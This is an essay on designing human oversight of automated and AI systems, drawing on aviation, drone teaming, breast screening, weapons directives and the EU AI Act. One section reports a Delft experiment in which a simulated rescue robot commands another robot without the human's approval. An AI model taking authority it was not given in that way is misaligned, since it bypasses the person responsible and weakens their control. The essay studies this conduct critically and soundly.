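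Management by exception began as advice to factory managers. In 1911 Frederick Taylor recommended that an assistant go through the reports first and point out the unusually good and bad results, so the manager would be free to think about policy. In the 1990s aviation planners proposed a similar role for air traffic controllers. Aircraft would choose their own routes, and controllers would step in only when there was a problem.

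In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) taught working controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers the rules of such a system and had them resolve invented incidents together, including communication failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. The controllers faced a double bind. If they stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify taking control back and added to their own workload, but if they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might be getting worse.

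Software that flags exceptions doesn't remove this problem, because someone has to set the threshold, and Dekker and Woods found that flags typically come too early or too late. A computer can measure the distance between two aircraft, but the controller also needs to know whether the crews are dealing with it. If both crews have seen each other and one is already turning, the controller has nothing to correct. Dekker and Woods mention a 1976 report on newly automated steelworks, where supervisors couldn't tell whether the automatic system was already compensating for a fault, and often let faults grow because they were afraid of interfering.

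The experiment involved a hypothetical system, so it can't show how often controllers would get the timing wrong. It does suggest using exception for work that a person can still correct afterwards, such as most of a coding agent's edits. It also suggests using consent for irreversible steps, provided that the request shows everything the machine is about to do, including the parts nobody asked for.

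### Who changes the division of work?

A fixed division of work between a person and an AI may suit quiet periods but fail in busy ones. The choice between adaptable automation, which the person adjusts, and adaptive automation, which adjusts itself, determines who has authority over that division.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) list the signals that an adaptive system can use: a critical event such as an incoming missile, a fall in the operator's performance, physiological signs such as heart rate, a model that predicts when the operator will struggle, or a combination of these. They describe an experiment in which people supervised a drone and a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, participants identified the drone's targets themselves. In another,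 software took over that task at a fixed point. In the adaptive condition, the software took over only if the participant had been noticing fewer than half of the changes on the map.

Participants with either kind of automation noticed more changes afterwards and rated their workload lower than those without it. Those in the adaptive condition did best. An earlier study of military air traffic controllers found that an aid for planning descents reduced workload more when it came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always available.

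Both studies found good results for performance and workload, but neither tested whether people could overrule the automation when it was wrong. An adaptive system can also be unpredictable, and an operator who doesn't know which tasks it has just taken over can hardly supervise them. Adaptable automation avoids most of that uncertainty but adds to the operator's workload. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that adaptive systems, at least at first, either ask permission to take over a task (consent) or announce that they will take it over unless the operator objects (exception).

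In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed reducing the burden of adaptable automation with an approach based on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play without describing every movement because the players already know the pattern. The coach can also add an instruction or rule something out. Similarly, an operator chooses from a set of known procedures, adds limits where necessary and leaves the remaining choices to the machine. This requires the person and the machine to share a model of how each task breaks down into smaller ones.

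A play called "fix the failing test" might allow a coding agent to edit one folder and run any test, forbid it to change the tests, and require it to stop before publishing anything. People choose a play's limits beforehand, so the agent has less opportunity to influence them than when it draws up a plan for approval.

According to the National Academies committee, experiments with drones found that playbooks reduced workload, even in conditions the plays were not designed for, and that users understood them easily. The committee also warns that people who give only high-level instructions may be less aware of the situation and less likely to notice that they need to step in. As of its 2022 report, nobody had combined playbooks with advanced AI based on deep learning.

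### A model of when a person should take over

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) allows for the possibility that a person who ought to intervene won't, whereas most rules for handing over control assume they will. In its model, Flip-Team, either a human or a machine controls a vehicle at any moment, and both have the same objective. The human can take over without the machine's agreement, but succeeds only with probability p, which represents how likely the person is to intervene in practice, given fatigue, trust and everything else that affects them.

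Suppose the machine is in control, and let D be the expected benefit of having the human control the vehicle instead. Taking over costs the human h in effort and disruption, and asking for a handover costs the machine a. Without the matrix algebra of the full version, the team has three options:

| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| The machine keeps control | 0 |
| The human overrides | p·D − h |
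| The machine asks and the human takes over | D − h − a |

In the paper's example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2. If D is 0.6 and the human is alert (p = 0.7), an override gains 0.12 and a handover gains 0.10, so the human should override. If p is only 0.3, an override loses 0.12 on average while a handover still gains 0.10, so the machine should ask.

An override by the human alone can be the best option only if

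p ≥ h / (h + a)

which is 0.6 here. Below that level, waiting for the person to step in is never the best plan, however badly the machine is doing. Either the machine keeps control or it hands over. This is a useful result for designers, because it shifts some of the responsibility for a takeover from an inattentive person to the machine.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height, with a simulated human whose p they set in advance.

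| Rule for who controls the drone | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 |
| Always the human | 43.2 |
| Always the machine | 45.6 |
| The human whenever the error exceeds a fixed limit | 55.3 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6 per cent lower than the human's and 11 per cent lower than the machine's. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35 and 47 per cent, which don't match its results. The fixed limit did worst because it caused switches that added more cost than they saved, which fits Dekker and Woods's doubts about thresholds.

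No real person took part, and the simulated one was always competent, so the model includes people who fail to step in but not people who make things worse by stepping in. Estimating p would also be difficult. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest counting how often the person takes over while the machine is in control and has not asked for help. That count can't distinguish someone who sensibly leaves a well-behaved machine alone from someone who has fallen asleep.

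### An agent that offered to give up authority

A machine may also take authority that nobody gave it. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025) reports a Delft University of Technology experiment on how a machine might regain trust afterwards. Thirty people each led a simulated search and rescue mission with two robots. HelperBot followed orders, while RescueBot explored by itself but had to ask the human before using HelperBot. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it and didn't ask the human first.

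RescueBot then promised all participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and gave the human a button to stop it from working with HelperBot.

| Average trust score | Promise only | Promise and less autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| Just after it | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| At the end | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Giving up authority did not restore trust. Scores continued to fall in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The simulation also slowed badly towards the end. Several participants complained about this, and it may have lowered their scores.

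Nine of the 15 participants who had the button used it to restrict RescueBot, and eight of those nine later lifted the restriction at least once. They seem to have treated the restriction as something to adjust during the mission, which is how adaptable automation should work. One participant in the other group apparently never noticed the breach, and wrote afterwards that the robots had acted entirely on the participant's decisions.

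Repairing trust may be the wrong goal here, because someone whose robot has just bypassed them has good reason to trust it less. A better test would be whether people who gain the power to restrict an agent catch more of its later mistakes, which Kroon did not measure. An agent that decides when to offer that power also still controls when it can be restricted, so it would be safer for the person to have the power from the start.

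### Radiologists and AI in Swedish breast screening

Another way to protect human judgement is to limit the machine to providing information. Parasuraman and colleagues report an experiment by Rovira in which people chose which enemy unit to attack and which of their own units to use. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Three others made recommendations: one ranked the pairings, one showed the top three and one recommended a single pairing. Correct recommendations helped people more than the plain list did. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three recommending aids, but not with the list. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, presumably because people had more reason to rely on it.

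The best large test of a division of roles in medicine instead lets the machine decide where human attention goes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI.

In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas to help radiologists detect cancers. It did not clear anyone by itself, and radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests.

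| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading work. The second is from HealthDay (2026), and the last two are from epocrates. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings, about 82 women against 93, could be due to chance. But the trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was no worse on this measure, and it did. The AI arrangement also caught a significantly larger share of cancers without more false alarms.

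Part of the success may come from how the work was divided. The radiologists still read the mammograms and made the decisions themselves, instead of approving a finished report from the software. The time saved came from skipping second readings of low-risk images, where a second radiologist had the least to add.

The software did gain some authority, because its score determined whether a second radiologist read the image. Only one radiologist read images that scored 9 or lower. In Norwegian screening data, about 13 per cent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening scored 9 or lower with the software version used in the Swedish trial, and about 6 per cent did with a newer version. The single reader might also search less carefully after seeing a low score.

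The trial tested the whole arrangement, so its results can't separate the effect of the roles from that of the software's quality. The results also don't show how often radiologists rejected a wrong mark or found a cancer that the software had scored as low risk. The patients benefited, which matters most, but a hospital that also wants to know whether its radiologists can still overrule the software would have to test that separately.

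### When the machine should overrule the person

In a few situations, it is safest to let the machine act against the person's commands. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has saved several lives, compares a fighter's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and then gives control back.

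Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up. An unconscious pilot can't consent, and management by exception is no better if the pilot has two seconds to object. The right action is also almost always the same. No pilot wants to fly into a hillside, so the system doesn't have to weigh competing goals.

Jalaeian and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that people must always be able to take full control because they are responsible for what a system does. They cite the two 737 MAX crashes as an example of what happens otherwise. Like the collision system, the MAX's MCAS software moved the aircraft's controls against the pilots' wishes, but it did so repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. The collision system acts only briefly and at the last moment, and pilots can override it. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's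 way above preventing a crash.

Parasuraman and colleagues allow the same kind of exception. They would let a machine carry out specific responses without permission when these protect a crew, but keep other decisions with the operator. The exception is easy to apply too broadly, since almost any company can describe its product as a safety system. It is reasonable only where the person has no time to act, the correct response is clear beforehand, and a false activation does little harm. The Patriot battery in Kuwait does not meet the last condition, because although its crew had very little time, a false activation killed two people.

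### Time, protection and practice

The right to overrule a machine does little good if people don't have time to review its output. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that people should have the ability and time to monitor the machine, and that the task should be one they could do, if necessary, without relying on it fully. An employer can calculate whether reviewers have enough time. If a radiologist needs three minutes to review a draft report carefully and the software produces 40 drafts an hour, each hour's drafts take 120 minutes to review. The hospital therefore needs at least two radiologists, or has to slow the software down.

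Mitchell and colleagues propose further rules for organisations that use AI agents:

- People regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Overseers take enforced breaks, share long jobs in shifts, and rotate between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.
- The person who approves an output has the expertise to judge it and doesn't benefit from approving it.
- Employers drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and reward good oversight.

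They see an advantage in several of these rules not depending on the overseer's judgement at the time. A scheduled shift ends even if the overseer hasn't noticed they are tired. They also suggest that an employer could watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and respond with a break or retraining. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance. If employers used it to rate their staff, people might learn to leave a report open for three minutes without reading it.

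Separating roles is difficult with AI agents because the person who approves the agent's actions is usually the one who wants the job finished. A second reviewer could approve the most serious steps, but if they rely on the agent's summary too, they may miss the same things as the first.

Protecting people who overrule the AI is the least studied of these measures. Many airlines have a rule against punishing pilots who abandon a landing, even if the landing would have been safe. A hospital could promise something similar to radiologists who reject the software's finding for a stated reason and turn out to be wrong. It could also require the same paperwork for accepting a finding as for rejecting one. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject the tool's highest scores but not to accept them, which made agreement the easier choice.

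Aviation has the most experience with manual practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when workload was low, include hand flying in training, and make clear when pilots should use the automation instead. Airlines could ignore this advice, and few of the pilots in a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues practised flying fully by hand.

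The FAA's advice was about flying by hand, but those pilots had more trouble with navigation. A practice rule should therefore cover the judgement people need to override the system. For a radiologist, that means reading some images from start to finish without an AI draft. For a programmer, it may mean finding the cause of an error before asking the agent.

Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly with older automation:

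| Measure | What studies have found | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | People miss more conflicts and follow advice more closely under time pressure | Setting staff numbers by how long a careful review takes |
| Manual practice | Periods of manual work kept people more engaged and helped them retain skills | Regular unaided work for people who oversee AI agents |
| Breaks and rotation | Attention to a quiet display fades within about half an hour | Schedules for people who approve an agent's actions |
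| Protection for overruling | Little direct evidence | Separate roles, no output targets, no penalty for a reasoned override |

Manual practice is the best supported of the proposals for keeping skills. The evidence comes from the National Academies committee's summary of experiments that alternated manual and automatic control. None of this research shows how much practice a person needs. A hospital would probably ask that first, since every unaided reading takes up time that the software was supposed to save.

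### What the law requires

The EU AI Act makes human control a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, override their output and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those overseers.

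Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. In Skitka's study, pairs of students who shared a computer aid did no better than individuals, so two officers who both start from the software's match may give less protection than the rule appears to provide.

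These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but amendments agreed in 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Until then, companies can prepare by planting errors and checking whether their overseers catch them. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, but these tests would be much better evidence of compliance than a stop button and a training certificate.

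The US Defense Department's standard is looser. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". US officials say the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that the standard doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

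This flexibility is practical because a ship under attack by many missiles can't wait for someone to approve each shot. But it also means a weapon could meet the standard even if nobody can reject an individual target. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring realistic testing, operator training, and approval by senior officials before the department develops or fields certain weapons. Those steps could expose a problem like the Patriot's false missile warnings before a crew has only a minute to deal with one.

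### Do oversight rules make unsafe systems look safe?

The policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green compared what 41 such policies expect of people with research on what people can do. Green argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies describe, because they defer to wrong advice and overrule good advice, yet the requirement makes an algorithm look safe enough to use. An agency can then adopt a flawed system, point to the official who has the last word, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The law would then be approving the mismatch between responsibility and authority that human factors researchers warn about.

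Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that people are not always as helpless as the first step implies, since the screeners in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores. But they had training, time and a separate source of information, and the county learned how well they had done only because of a software fault. Their success supports Green's demand for evidence at least as much as it weakens the argument against oversight.

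Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's diagnosis, but they would keep the overseer and require developers and employers to provide better conditions for the work. They think AI agents need human oversight because nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do, and testing long sequences of actions is expensive. This argument is reasonable for agents, which constantly meet new situations, but weaker for a fixed scoring tool, which an agency can test thoroughly before use. Most of the proposed working rules are also untested with AI agents, so a company could adopt all of them and gain the same false reassurance that worries Green.

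The legal scholar Johann Laux offered a third answer in 2023. Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and wants institutions designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Laux also separates decisions that can't take effect without a person from decisions that a person may correct afterwards, which is close to the difference between consent and exception. A rule that treats the two alike could require a person to approve decisions in advance when that person instead needs to be alerted to problems.

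Green's remedy is incomplete because approval before use can't catch what goes wrong later. The fault in Allegheny County's scores came to light after the tool was in use, and screeners limited the damage in the meantime. Even if an institution reviews its systems regularly, someone still has to deal with cases that arrive between reviews.

The criticism is strongest against laws that accept a person's presence as proof of control. Article 14 goes further by requiring effective oversight, but a regulator could still reduce that requirement to a checklist. The outcome will depend largely on what evidence regulators accept and whether they are willing to refuse a system when a company's own tests show that its overseers can't catch the errors that matter.
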